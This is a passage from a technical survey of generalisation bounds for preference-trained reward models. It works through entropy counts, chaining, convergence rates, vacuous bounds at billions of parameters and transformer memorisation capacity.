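Normalisation is the hardest of the three. Every multi-layer theorem in the table replaces it with a step that shortens vectors longer than 1 and leaves shorter ones unchanged. This step never increases the distance between two vectors, whereas real normalisation amplifies errors in short ones. Implementations limit the effect by adding a small constant to the mean square before taking the root. With the common value of 0.00001, one normalisation step can multiply an error by up to 316. Two such steps in each of 32 layers would add as much as about 180 nats per parameter to the direct count.

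## How finely must the class be counted, and what error rate follows?

A resolution of 1/n adds little to a bound based on parameter count, because the resolution enters only through a logarithm. Going from 1,000 pairs to 26 million makes the grid 26,000 times finer but adds only about 10 nats per parameter. The closeness bound is then of order P·log n/n, which shrinks as data accumulate. Norm-based bounds have the form C/ε², which equals Cn² at ε = 1/n, where C combines the squared norms, the amplification by later layers and some logarithms.

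The closeness bound of 3ζ/n then becomes at least 3Cn. If C is 1 or more, the bound is vacuous for every n, and more data make it worse. With a smaller C, it becomes vacuous at a larger n, beyond about 320 pairs when C = 0.001 and δ = 5%. The regret bound of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, which fixes the resolution at 1/n, would fail for such a class in the same way.

### Letting the bracket size vary

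For a general bracket size ε, the elementary proof gives the threshold

ζ = nε + log N[](ε) + log(1/δ),

and the closeness bound is still 3ζ/n. The first term grows with the bracket size, while the second falls. With entropy C/ε², the sum is smallest at ε = (2C/n)^(1/3), where the first two terms come to about

1.9·C^(1/3)·n^(2/3).

The threshold now grows more slowly than n, so the closeness bound falls as 5.7·(C/n)^(1/3). It drops below 1 once n exceeds about 180C. Excluding the constant reward requires a bound below 0.293, which takes an n of about 7,200C.

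For linear rewards with 8 billion weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, Maurey's argument bounds the covering entropy at resolution ε by 23.5/ε² nats. A cover at resolution ε gives brackets of size 2ε, so the bracketing entropy at bracket size δ is at most C/δ² with C = 94. With n = 26 million pairs, the best bracket size is 0.019 and the threshold is about 750,000 nats, which gives a closeness bound of 0.087. Setting the bracket size to 1/n instead gives 6 × 10¹⁶ nats, and counting parameters gives about 150 billion. Both are far too large for a useful bound with this many pairs.

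*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar bound for data in which each new input may depend on earlier outcomes. It uses a cover of the log-probabilities instead of brackets, and a cover at resolution ε adds log N(ε) + 2nε to the bound.

### Chaining

Using a single bracket size is wasteful because the proof counts every function at the finest level, even where a rough description would be enough. Chaining instead uses a sequence of covers, each twice as fine as the one before. It approximates a reward function in steps, starting at the function's nearest neighbour in the coarsest cover and moving to its nearest neighbour in each finer cover.

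The chance part of the function's log-likelihood is the sum of the chance parts of these steps. A step at scale t changes the log-likelihood of a pair by an amount of order t, so its random effect over n pairs is of order t√n. The number of possible steps at that scale is roughly a power of N(t), and the largest of their random effects is about t·√(n·log N(t)). Fine scales have many more steps, but each step is small. Adding up the scales gives approximately

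√n · ∫ √(log N(t)) dt.

If the entropy at scale t is C/t², each scale contributes about √(Cn). The number of scales is logarithmic in n, so the total is about √(Cn) times a logarithmic factor.

Sara van de Geer's book and the 1995 paper by Wong and Shen both apply this idea to likelihoods. They use brackets at every scale and measure their size in unsquared Hellinger distance. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) restates Wong and Shen's theorem with two universal constants, c₁ and c₂. Suppose the radius h satisfies

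∫₀^h √(log N[](t)) dt ≤ c₁·√n·h².

Then, except with probability 2·exp(−c₂nh²), every candidate at Hellinger distance h or more from the truth has a log-likelihood more than c₂nh² nats below the truth's.

With entropy C/t², this integral diverges near zero. Wong and Shen's original condition avoids this by starting the integral at a small multiple of h². The integral is then about √C·log(1/h), and the condition holds when h² is of order √(C/n), up to logarithmic factors. If rewards are bounded, the same argument inside the ball of radius h limits the gains from chance, so the threshold can also fall to order √(Cn).

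Chaining tightens the bound on the squared distance by a factor of (n/C)^(1/6), from (C/n)^(1/3) to (C/n)^(1/2). In the linear example this factor is only 8, and constants and logarithms could easily cancel it. The cruder method may therefore give a smaller bound at a particular n, even though its rate is worse.

### The rates

A cover of the rewards works for both methods, because shifting its reward differences up and down by 2ε gives brackets whose Hellinger size is also proportional to ε. The table gives bounds on the squared Hellinger distance, up to constants and logarithms.

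| Entropy at resolution ε | One bracket size | Maximum likelihood with chaining | Best possible estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| P·log(1/ε) | P/n | P/n | P/n |
| C·ε^(−α), α below 2 | (C/n)^(1/(1+α)) | (C/n)^(2/(2+α)) | (C/n)^(2/(2+α)) |
| C·ε^(−2) | (C/n)^(1/3) | (C/n)^(1/2) | (C/n)^(1/2) |
| C·ε^(−α), α above 2 | (C/n)^(1/(1+α)) | (C/n)^(1/α) | (C/n)^(2/(2+α)) |

Statisticians often report the unsquared distance, which halves these exponents. For example, *A robust and powerful method for assessing replicability of high dimensional data* (2023) gives a rate of n^(−1/4) for an entropy of order ε^(−2).

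The last two columns follow *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (Bilodeau, Foster and Roy, 2021). Its upper bound for maximum likelihood uses bracketing entropy and a slightly smoothed estimate. The best possible rate depends only on the entropy over sampled inputs, which can be far smaller than the bracketing entropy.

Above α = 2, maximum likelihood can perform worse than the best method, not just have a weaker proven bound. Bilodeau and colleagues construct a class with binary outcomes in which the truth is a fair coin flip and every prediction lies between 7/16 and 9/16. When α = 4, the squared error of maximum likelihood falls no faster than about n^(−1/4), while another estimator achieves n^(−1/3). That estimator builds a cover from half the data and averages its members using the other half, a procedure that would be infeasible for a transformer.

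The entropy exponent alone is not enough to conclude that maximum likelihood performs badly on a particular class. *Global rates of convergence in log-concave density estimation* (2014) suggested that maximum likelihood would be suboptimal for log-concave densities in four or more dimensions, where α is above 2, but *Optimality of Maximum Likelihood for Log-Concave Density Estimation and Bounded Convex Regression* (2019) proved that it achieves the optimal rate there.

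### Why log-loss permits fast rates

For a finite class of M candidates, the elementary proof gives an error of order (log M)/n, known as a fast rate, whereas many generalisation theorems give a slow rate, √((log M)/n). The difference comes from how the proof treats noise.

Suppose a candidate's reward differences are all wrong by a small amount t. Its average excess log-loss over r* is about σ′t²/2, where σ′ is the sigmoid's slope at the true difference. The variance of the excess loss is about σ′t², twice the average, so more accurate candidates are less noisy to compare with r*.

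If a candidate's average excess loss is μ per pair, its log-likelihood on n pairs is lower than that of r* by nμ nats on average, with a standard deviation of √(2nμ). Among M such candidates, the largest chance gain is about √(2·log M) standard deviations, or 2√(nμ·log M) nats, which offsets the deficit only when μ is below about 4·log M/n. A proof that uses the same variance bound for every candidate, however close it is to r*, can only bound μ to order √(log M/n). With log M = 1,000 and a million pairs, these bounds are 0.004 and roughly 0.03.

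For log-loss, the likelihood-ratio proof gets the fast rate without a separate variance assumption because it works with the square root of the ratio. This bounds the Hellinger distance H, but the excess log-loss can be much larger. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, proves that the expected excess is at most 6H² plus a contribution from outcomes that are more than four times as likely under the truth as under the candidate. No such outcomes exist if the two reward differences are within log 4 (about 1.39) of each other.

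Even when the functions are bounded, a fast rate can come with a large constant factor. In *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026), the entropy bound alone would give the slow rate. A property of the Hellinger loss improves the rate to 1/n but multiplies the bound by e^(B/2), where B caps the size of the fitted function. At B = 10, that factor is about 150.

Localisation refines the argument by counting only candidates close to the truth, since more distant ones can't fit well enough to matter. For a model with P parameters, covering a ball of radius h around the true parameters at resolution h/10 takes about 3P nats, whatever h is. This removes the log n that came from counting the whole class at resolution 1/n, leaving an error of order P/n. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses this kind of argument for preference log-loss, with preference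 probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1.

Removing the logarithm isn't always possible. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that estimating a Gaussian mean has an error of order 1/n, while another class whose entropy also grows as log(1/ε) has an error of at least order (log n)/n. Deep networks pose a further difficulty because the functions near r* don't correspond to one small ball of weights.

### A fast rate for transformers

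Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, localise with offset Rademacher complexity. Let g be a candidate's excess loss and let τ₁, …, τₙ be random signs. The complexity is the average, over the signs and the data, of

the largest value, over candidates, of (1/n)·Σᵢ [τᵢ·g(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)²/M].

The first part measures how well the class can fit random signs. The second penalises candidates with a large excess loss, which removes the need to choose a radius. For a loss whose slope is at most 1, M is twice the sum of the caps on the target function and the network's output.

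For a single-layer, single-head transformer, the theorem bounds the expected excess loss by

(2M/n)·(1 + log N(ε)) + 8ε,

plus an approximation error if the class doesn't contain the target. N(ε) is the average covering number on the sampled inputs. When the entropy grows only as log(1/ε), a resolution of 1/n gives a rate of 1/n up to a logarithm.

The proof assumes that g is never negative. Under realizability, g is nonnegative on average over the possible labels for a pair, but it can be negative for an individual label. A reward that overstates the probability of the label the annotator gave has a lower loss than r* on that pair. This proof therefore doesn't fully cover noisy preferences, although the likelihood-ratio proof gives the same rate for squared Hellinger distance.

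Li and colleagues also state a 1/n rate for norm-based classes, but this doesn't follow from their covering lemma. The lemma gives an entropy proportional to 1/ε², while the theorem uses the logarithm of that quantity. If the theorem used the entropy itself, the best choice of ε would give a rate of only n^(−1/3). Their rank-based bound does have logarithmic entropy, but it omits the width d, even though a d × d matrix of rank ρ has about 2dρ free parameters when ρ is small. Counting these parameters preserves the 1/n rate but makes the bound much larger.

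### Deep reward models that grow with the data

These results all assume that the class contains r*, or leave the approximation error as a separate term. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound both the approximation error and the estimation error, and choose the network to balance them. They study fully connected ReLU networks rather than transformers. Each prompt is a vector of d_in numbers between 0 and 1, and each response in a fixed, finite set has its own subnetwork. The true reward has smoothness β, roughly meaning that it has β bounded derivatives.

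They keep the width fixed as n grows and increase the depth L. Ignoring logarithms, the two errors are:

- **Approximation error:** L^(−2β/d_in), because deeper networks can follow a smooth function more closely.
- **Estimation error:** L/√n. The number of parameters grows as L and the entropy as L², and the proof uses the slow rate, √(entropy/n).

These are equal when L = n^(d_in/(2d_in + 4β)), which gives

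mean squared reward error ≲ n^(−β/(d_in + 2β)).

The result also requires enough comparisons to connect all the responses. Luo and colleagues give an example with four responses in a chain, where annotators compare the last two only once. The factor in front of the error bound then grows in proportion to n, which cancels any benefit from more data.

The rate depends strongly on the input dimension. With β = 2 and d_in = 10, the error falls as n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many pairs. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the rate becomes n^(−1/2,050), and going from one pair to 26 million reduces this factor by less than 1%.

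A faster rate is possible for the same kind of problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) bounds a truncated Kullback-Leibler divergence for networks that take embeddings as input. In the most favourable case, where preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, the rate is n^(−2β/(d_in + 2β)). The exponent is twice that of Luo and colleagues, as expected when a fast-rate argument replaces a slow one. Halving the error at d_in = 10 and β = 2 would then take about 11 times as many pairs, but with 4,096 dimensions the error would still fall extremely slowly.

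Stronger assumptions about the reward can reduce this dependence. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) models preference scores as compositions of simpler functions, such as sums of single-variable functions. The rate can then depend on the number of variables in each component rather than in the whole input. Whether human preferences have this structure in a language model's embeddings is an empirical question.

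### Clear preferences and regret

Luo and colleagues also bound regret, the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. They assume a margin condition, under which the best response rarely wins by only a little. For a parameter m between 0 and 1, the share of prompts where its probability of beating another response is within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^(m/(1−m)). At m = 1/2 this share is proportional to t, and a larger m means clearer preferences. The regret is then at most of order

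(mean squared reward error)^(1/(3−2m)).

Without a margin condition, the exponent is 1/3, but a simple argument improves it to 1/2. The regret from choosing the wrong response is at most twice the largest reward error on that prompt, so the average regret is at most of the order of the root-mean-square error. Using the same bound in the original proof improves the exponent under the margin condition to 1/(2−m). The original and improved exponents under that condition both approach 1 as m approaches 1.

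In simulations, Luo and colleagues made preferences less clear by replacing the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share of pairs changed.

### What the rates promise for a fixed model

A rate of this kind describes a sequence of networks, with a different one for each n. For β = 2, d_in = 10 and 26 million pairs, the network in the theorem of Luo and colleagues has about a million layers, each about a million units wide, and roughly 10¹⁸ parameters. The number of parameters eventually grows more slowly than n, but it remains larger than n until there are about 10²⁴ pairs. At 26 million pairs, the error bound is around two million before including its unspecified constant.

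Their experiments used much smaller networks, with 3 to 13 layers and widths of 4 to 4,096, trained on 16,384 pairs. Regret first fell as the networks grew and then rose, but a broad range of sizes performed almost equally well. This supports a trade-off between approximation and estimation, but not the theorem's recommended sizes.

A pretrained transformer stays the same size as n grows, so the entropy of its class per pair goes to zero, but any approximation error remains. At a given n, the bound depends on the actual entropy and the constants. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million pairs has about 300 parameters per pair, so a bound of order P/n is far above 1 even without the logarithmic factors.

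## Do the bounds say anything at billions of parameters?

The bounds are vacuous for reward models with every weight trainable. A closeness bound is uninformative above 1, and the simple 16-bit count gives a bound of about 770 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and about 160,000 for one with 72 billion, given the datasets that developers used to train them.

### The models and their data

The smaller model belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs. The larger one comes from *WorldPM*, in which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The preferred answer in each pair is the one with more net votes. They then fine-tuned the models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Both groups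 used the Bradley-Terry loss. The calculations below assume that training adjusts all the weights.

They also treat every pair as an independent draw from fixed preferences. This assumption favors the bounds, since a vote total combines many people's choices. Liu and colleagues departed further from it when training an experimental 8-billion-parameter model. They took pairs that their curation had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added the pairs to the training data. The model's average score on seven benchmarks still rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

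### The two tests for 8 billion parameters

With 16-bit weights, the entropy is 89 billion nats, so for 26 million pairs the threshold is about 3,400 nats per pair. The bound is therefore vacuous by both tests. The threshold is about 10,000 times the limit of a third of a nat per pair for the closeness bound, and about 4,900 times the limit of 0.693 nats per pair for excluding the constant reward.

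The closeness bound falls below 1 only when

n > 3 × 89 billion ≈ 270 billion pairs,

or about 30 comparisons from every person on Earth. The version of the proof for finite classes has 1.5 in place of 3, which lowers the requirement to 130 billion. The test for the constant reward has an even simpler form, because log 2 appears on both sides and cancels. The set can't exclude the constant reward until the number of pairs exceeds the number of bits in the stored weights, which is 128 billion here.

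The next table gives the number of pairs needed to bring the closeness bound below 1 under three entropy estimates. The grid estimate uses the theorem of Kong and colleagues with weights between −1 and 1. The norm-based estimate assumes that each layer amplifies errors by a factor of 5, which is the value when every spectral norm is 1, and sets every other factor in the bound to 1. The smallest model has 28 layers, the 8-billion-parameter model has 32, and the largest has 80.

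| Model | Pairs used | 16-bit count | Grid theorem | Norm-based, factor 5 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 26 million | 20 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 26 million | 270 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁴⁵ |
| WorldPM, 72 billion | 15 million | 2.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹¹² |

The test for the constant reward requires about half as many pairs as the other test under the first two estimates and about a ninth as many under the third, but every model still fails both tests under every estimate.

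### Per-layer factors in trained networks

The norm-based estimate depends heavily on the per-layer factor. With 32 layers and 26 million pairs, the closeness bound falls below 1 only if that factor is at most 1.21, even with every other term set to 1. The other terms are rarely that small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that preserves lengths can contribute a squared norm of 17 million, which makes the bound vacuous even if the layers don't amplify errors.

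Measurements on trained models suggest factors far above 5. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (Emadi, 2026) reports the spectral norms of query-key products, measured to predict when attention scores would overflow an 8-bit number format. The average over layers was 4.9 for Mistral-7B, 198 for Llama-2-13B and 584 for Llama-2-70B. In these models, attention takes vectors of length about √d and divides the scores by the square root of the head width, whereas the norm-based theorems use vectors of length at most 1. Under the theorems' convention, Mistral-7B's 4.9 becomes 4.9 × 4,096/√128, or about 1,770. If the other norms are 1 and every layer has this average norm, the per-layer factor is about 7,100 and the required number of pairs is around 10²⁴¹.

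Actual attention scores are much smaller than these norms permit. Emadi calculates that if token vectors point in random directions, the chance of any score in Mistral-7B exceeding 3.5% of its worst-case value is at most one in a million for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Real token vectors align with the key matrices somewhat more than random ones do, but the measured scores still left a wide margin.

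Developers can also limit amplification during training, but this can reduce accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) capped the weight norms of language models with 145 million parameters to bound the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit change in the input. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. A constrained model matched the baseline only when the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, that model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so it was far from the worst case its bound allows.

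A grid count depends only on the logarithm of the amplification, but a factor of 10²⁶⁴ could still add up to 608 nats per first-layer weight.

### How many parameters can a dataset support?

The same arithmetic gives the largest class for which a dataset is informative. Each 16-bit parameter contributes 11.1 nats, and each nat requires 3 pairs, so n pairs support about n/33 free parameters. The 80,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used as seed data support about 2,400 parameters, fewer than the 4,096 weights in the output head of a typical 8-billion-parameter model.

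A guarantee about a policy requires more pairs, because it also depends on κ and the coverage coefficient C. With reward differences of up to 5, C = 1 and an allowed shortfall of 0.5, each nat requires about 14,000 pairs by the direct route. An 8-billion-parameter model then needs 1.3 × 10¹⁵ pairs, or about 150,000 comparisons per person. If reward differences can reach 10 and the allowed shortfall doubles to 1, the model needs 4.7 × 10¹⁶ pairs. With the original reward differences and shortfall but C = 130, it needs 2 × 10¹⁹.

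| Dataset | Pairs | 16-bit parameters for a closeness bound below 1 | 16-bit parameters for the policy guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest WorldPM fine-tuning set | 7,000 | 210 | 0 |
| Skywork seed data | 80,000 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Largest WorldPM fine-tuning set | 800,000 | 24,000 | 4 |
| WorldPM training data | 15 million | 450,000 | 93 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 curated data | 26 million | 780,000 | 160 |

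The last column uses C = 1 and reward differences of up to 5.

### What the models learn anyway

None of this shows that the reward models are inaccurate. In an early version of their work, Liu and colleagues found that after training on about 290,000 pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, in average score on six benchmarks. The closeness bound at that point is about 900,000.

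The bound also ranks models in the wrong order. With the same 26 million pairs, it is 13 times higher for 8 billion parameters than for 0.6 billion. But among the models built on Qwen3, a family of open language models, the average benchmark score rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on questions with verifiable answers, where more data improved larger models on more of the benchmarks and often didn't improve smaller ones. These results don't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the class already contains the true reward. A larger class is more likely to contain a good approximation to it. The theorem accounts for the entropy but not for this benefit, and a developer choosing a model size has to weigh both.

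Performance also depends on data quality, which n doesn't measure. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs, the model was no better than one trained on the seed data alone, whereas adding curated pairs kept improving performance. The bound for a fixed class falls at the same rate in both cases, because it measures how well a model predicts whatever preferences generated the labels. Learning those preferences accurately doesn't help on a benchmark if they are a poor guide to quality.

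A reward model's loss on new pairs can also be estimated directly, without a covering number. Wang and colleagues trained for a single epoch, so the model saw each pair only once, and its loss on a batch before the update estimated its loss on new pairs. This measures how well one model predicts, but not how far other rewards that fit the data well disagree with it.

### What are symbolic bounds for?

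Most theorists never calculate a numerical value for the entropy. Zhan and colleagues define the bracketing number for a general reward class and give linear rewards as an example where they can bound it. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which studies how to learn a good policy from recorded data with few human comparisons, also measures complexity by the bracketing number of a general reward class. *LEASE* (2024) bounds the total squared error in predicted preferences by C·log(N[](1/n)/δ), where C is an "absolute constant" without a stated value.

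This is reasonable when the aim is to understand how error depends on the data. If two methods use the same class and dataset, the entropy is the same for both, so we can compare their bounds on the other factors. The FREEHAND theorem shows that the data need to cover only the target policy, which is useful to know even if nobody can calculate log N[](1/n). Poor coverage is a problem even when the entropy is negligible. In the two-candidate example from Zhan and colleagues, the entropy is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but nobody can tell the candidates apart using the recorded sequences.

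The symbolic approach gives weaker support for claims about efficiency. A bound proportional to 1/n means that the error must eventually fall at least that fast, but while the bound is above 1, it does not restrict the error. Test losses can still follow a regular pattern in that range. The theorem does not predict either of Wang and colleagues' findings, that the loss fell as a power of the number of pairs for every model size on tests of spotting flawed responses, and that it showed no clear trend on tests of subjective preference.

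The same difficulty affects the online result of Ben Yahmed and colleagues. They conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly, because κ no longer appears in the leading term of their regret bound. But for an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards between −5 and 5, ignoring omitted constants and logarithms, the leading term exceeds the other term only after about 10¹⁹ rounds, even if the eluder dimension D is 1. For smaller classes, the improvement can matter after far fewer rounds.

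An algorithm is also incomplete without a numerical threshold, because the threshold determines which functions belong to the confidence set. Publishing the constants doesn't always solve the problem. One experiment by Ben Yahmed and colleagues used linear rewards with 10 parameters, rewards between −2 and 2, and 2,000 rounds. Their general formula gives a threshold of more than 20,000 nats, but the log-likelihoods of any two rewards in the class can differ by at most 8,000 nats on 2,000 pairs, so the set would have contained the whole class throughout. They used a separate implementation for the linear case, which performed better than the competing methods, and left an efficient implementation for general classes to future work.

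### Choosing the threshold by hand

Anyone who wants to use a confidence set with a large reward model would have to choose ζ by hand. One option is to keep every function whose average loss per pair is within 0.01 nats of the best, which gives a threshold of 260,000 nats for 26 million pairs. Another is to use the penalised version of FREEHAND and tune the penalty strength on validation data.

The first loss is the high-probability guarantee that the set contains r*. The theorem bounds the probability that the set excludes r* by N[](1/n)·e^(1−ζ). With ζ = 260,000 nats and the 16-bit count in place of the bracketing entropy, this is about e^(89 billion), which is useless as a bound on a probability. The hand-chosen set may still contain r*, but the theorem gives no reason to believe it does.

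Lowering the threshold ζ doesn't restore the closeness guarantee either, because the bound also has a separate entropy term. For 8 billion parameters and 26 million pairs, that term adds about 6,800 to the bound even when ζ is zero.

The cautious learner's policy is still guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy if the set contains r*, however the developer chose the threshold ζ. Validation data can help a developer find a threshold that works well in practice, but they don't give the probability that the set contains r* unless a separate argument connects them to r*.

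Researchers already set the parameter that controls the width of confidence intervals by hand for much smaller networks. When Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared their method with two neural-network algorithms, they set this width parameter to 1.0, as the original paper had. The networks had 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 3,150 parameters. By the 16-bit count, the experiment's 2,000 comparisons support a network of only 60 parameters.

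### Which conclusions depend on the constants?

The factor of 3 in the closeness bound comes from one proof, and a better proof could reduce it. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 26 million pairs, the factor would have to fall below 0.0003 to bring the bound under 1. The proof for a single best-fitting function already achieves a factor of 1. Even with that factor and only one bit per weight, the bound for the 0.6-billion-parameter model is 16. The failure at this scale therefore doesn't depend on the proof constants or number format.

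Larger constants increase the number of pairs required. With rewards between −5 and 5, the threshold of Ben Yahmed and colleagues multiplies the entropy by 660. For 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, it would take about 6 trillion pairs to guarantee that this threshold excludes even the worst-fitting function possible, which loses 10 nats on every pair.

The exact requirement for a policy guarantee is less certain, because it depends on κ, C and the allowed shortfall as well as on the constants. Changing the range of rewards or the coverage can change the requirement by several orders of magnitude. But if the closeness bound for a fully trained model is already vacuous, changing κ or C can't make it informative, because the bound involves neither.

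A lower entropy could make the closeness bound informative. The 16-bit count is an upper bound on the entropy, and the set of rewards that matter for the proof may be much smaller. With 26 million pairs, the closeness bound falls below 1 when the entropy is under about 8.7 million nats. For 8 billion parameters, that is 0.01% of the 16-bit count, or 0.0016 bits per weight.

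## Is the looseness in the proof or in the class?

The looseness is mostly in the class. Transformers trained on random data store between 0.5 and 4 bits per weight, and the entropy of a class can't be lower than the information its members can store. A better proof might therefore cut the 16-bit count by a factor of 5 to 30, but an informative closeness bound would need a factor of 10,000, which would leave 0.0016 bits per weight.

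### A lower limit on the entropy

Suppose a reward class can match every labelling of some set of k pairs, always giving the preferred response a reward at least 1 higher. Two functions that match different labellings disagree about some pair, so their reward differences for that pair are at least 2 apart. Their rewards for one of its responses are then at least 1 apart, so no function is within 0.49 of both. Since there are 2^k labellings, a cover at that resolution needs at least 2^k functions, and the metric entropy is at least 0.69k nats.

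The usual measure of k is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every pattern of positive and negative outputs. The pseudo-dimension replaces zero with a separate threshold for each input, and for a neural network with a fixed architecture the two are equal. If a class can produce every pattern on the 2n responses in n pairs, it can match any labels by giving preferred responses positive rewards and the others negative ones. (This assumes that no response appears in two pairs.)

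In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) bound the capacity of networks with activations such as ReLU. They prove that the largest VC dimension for P parameters and L layers lies between c·P·L·log(P/L) and C·P·L·log P, for unspecified constants c and C. Capacity can therefore grow faster than the parameter count. Their lower bound comes from a network that stores labels as the binary digits of its weights. The input selects a weight and a digit position, and the later layers extract that digit. For 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, their settings put 56 labels in each weight, enough for about 450 billion inputs.

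This doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because softmax attention is not piecewise linear and 56 digits don't fit in a 16-bit weight. A 16-bit network with 8 billion parameters has at most 2^(128 billion) settings, so it can't produce every pattern on more than 128 billion inputs.

### How much do transformers memorise?

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can fit any labels on k sequences with about √k parameters, up to logarithmic factors, provided that different tokens have well-separated vectors. This is the fewest possible, again up to logarithmic factors. But each parameter needs about √k bits, so the total is still about k bits. For the 52 million responses in 26 million pairs, that is roughly 7,200 parameters of 7,200 bits each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

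*Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves, by counting the possible networks, that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to k at a fixed precision. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) finds linear growth even without a limit on precision, for one-layer transformers that must reproduce a whole next-token distribution for each context.

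These theorems show what some setting of the weights can do. Several groups have measured what training achieves, using random data so that the model can't succeed by learning a general rule:

- Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random token strings of increasing total length until the amount stored stopped rising. Models with 16-bit weights held 3.51 bits per parameter on average. Going to 32 bits raised this only to 3.83, so training made little use of the extra digits.
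- Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, and counted a sequence as memorised at 90% accuracy per bit. Capacity grew linearly with P, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.
- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, gave each four-token input a single random label, which is the closest of the three to a reward model's task. They found about 0.785 bits per parameter.

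A preference label carries at most one bit, so these rates give the approximate size of a model that could memorise arbitrary labels on all 26 million pairs.

| Experiment | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 26 million labels | Labels that 8 billion parameters could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | 3.51 | 7.4 million | 28 billion |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 | 26 to 52 million | 4 to 8 billion |
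| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 33 million | 6.3 billion |

The last column extrapolates from much smaller models. Even so, the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model has 600 million parameters, more than ten times the largest requirement in the table.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge the linear law in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, tuning the training settings for each dataset and allowing up to 40,000 passes over the data. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only logarithmically. They attribute the linear growth in earlier experiments to insufficient training and tuning.

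However, their parameter count leaves out the embeddings, and the vocabulary grows in proportion to the number of facts. The number of remaining weights grows only as the square of a logarithm, so at a fixed precision they could not hold that many independent facts alone. The embeddings must hold much of the information, but a reward model's vocabulary doesn't grow with its data. If better training does raise capacity, the class is even larger than the table suggests.

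### The confidence set of a class that memorises

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 5, and the class can fit any labels on the n training pairs while still taking any allowed values elsewhere. The best-fitting reward then gives 5 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one. At ζ = 0, the confidence set contains every function that does the same. These functions agree on the training pairs, but on a new pair one can give a reward difference of 5 and another −5. The diameter is therefore 10, the largest possible value, so no proof can give a smaller bound for this class.

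The set at ζ = 0 also excludes the truth. If annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, r* has a loss of about 0.562 nats per pair, while the memorising reward has a loss of 0.007. Any threshold that admits r* must therefore be at least 0.556n, or about 14 million nats for 26 million pairs. This limit holds however the threshold is derived, and it exceeds the third of a nat per pair at which the elementary closeness bound becomes vacuous.

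That bound is also close to the best possible here, in the sense that the confidence set contains reward models far from the truth. At Song and Ye's rate, an 8-billion-parameter transformer has enough capacity to memorise all the training labels and still predict the wrong response on every pair in a fresh test set of a billion. Where annotators choose a response 75% of the time, this member of the set gives it a probability of 0.7%. Its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is 0.43, compared with 0.034 for the constant reward.

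This argument applies to the full class. Caps on rank or norm, such as those Truong uses, can lower the entropy by removing functions that memorise, but the smaller class must still contain r*.

### Random labels in practice

The standard test of whether training can reach such functions is to randomise the labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained common networks on a standard set of images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, although the same networks generalised well when trained on the real ones. The 2026 paper concludes that the class is not simple even when restricted to the functions that training can effectively reach.

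Language models behave similarly. *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 on questions paired with either true answers or random 32-character strings. In both cases, the training loss was near zero after 100 epochs and performance on standard questions hardly changed. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), a pretrained GPT-2 with only 1,000 free parameters memorised random orderings of bytes. The same network could not do this efficiently when it started from random weights.

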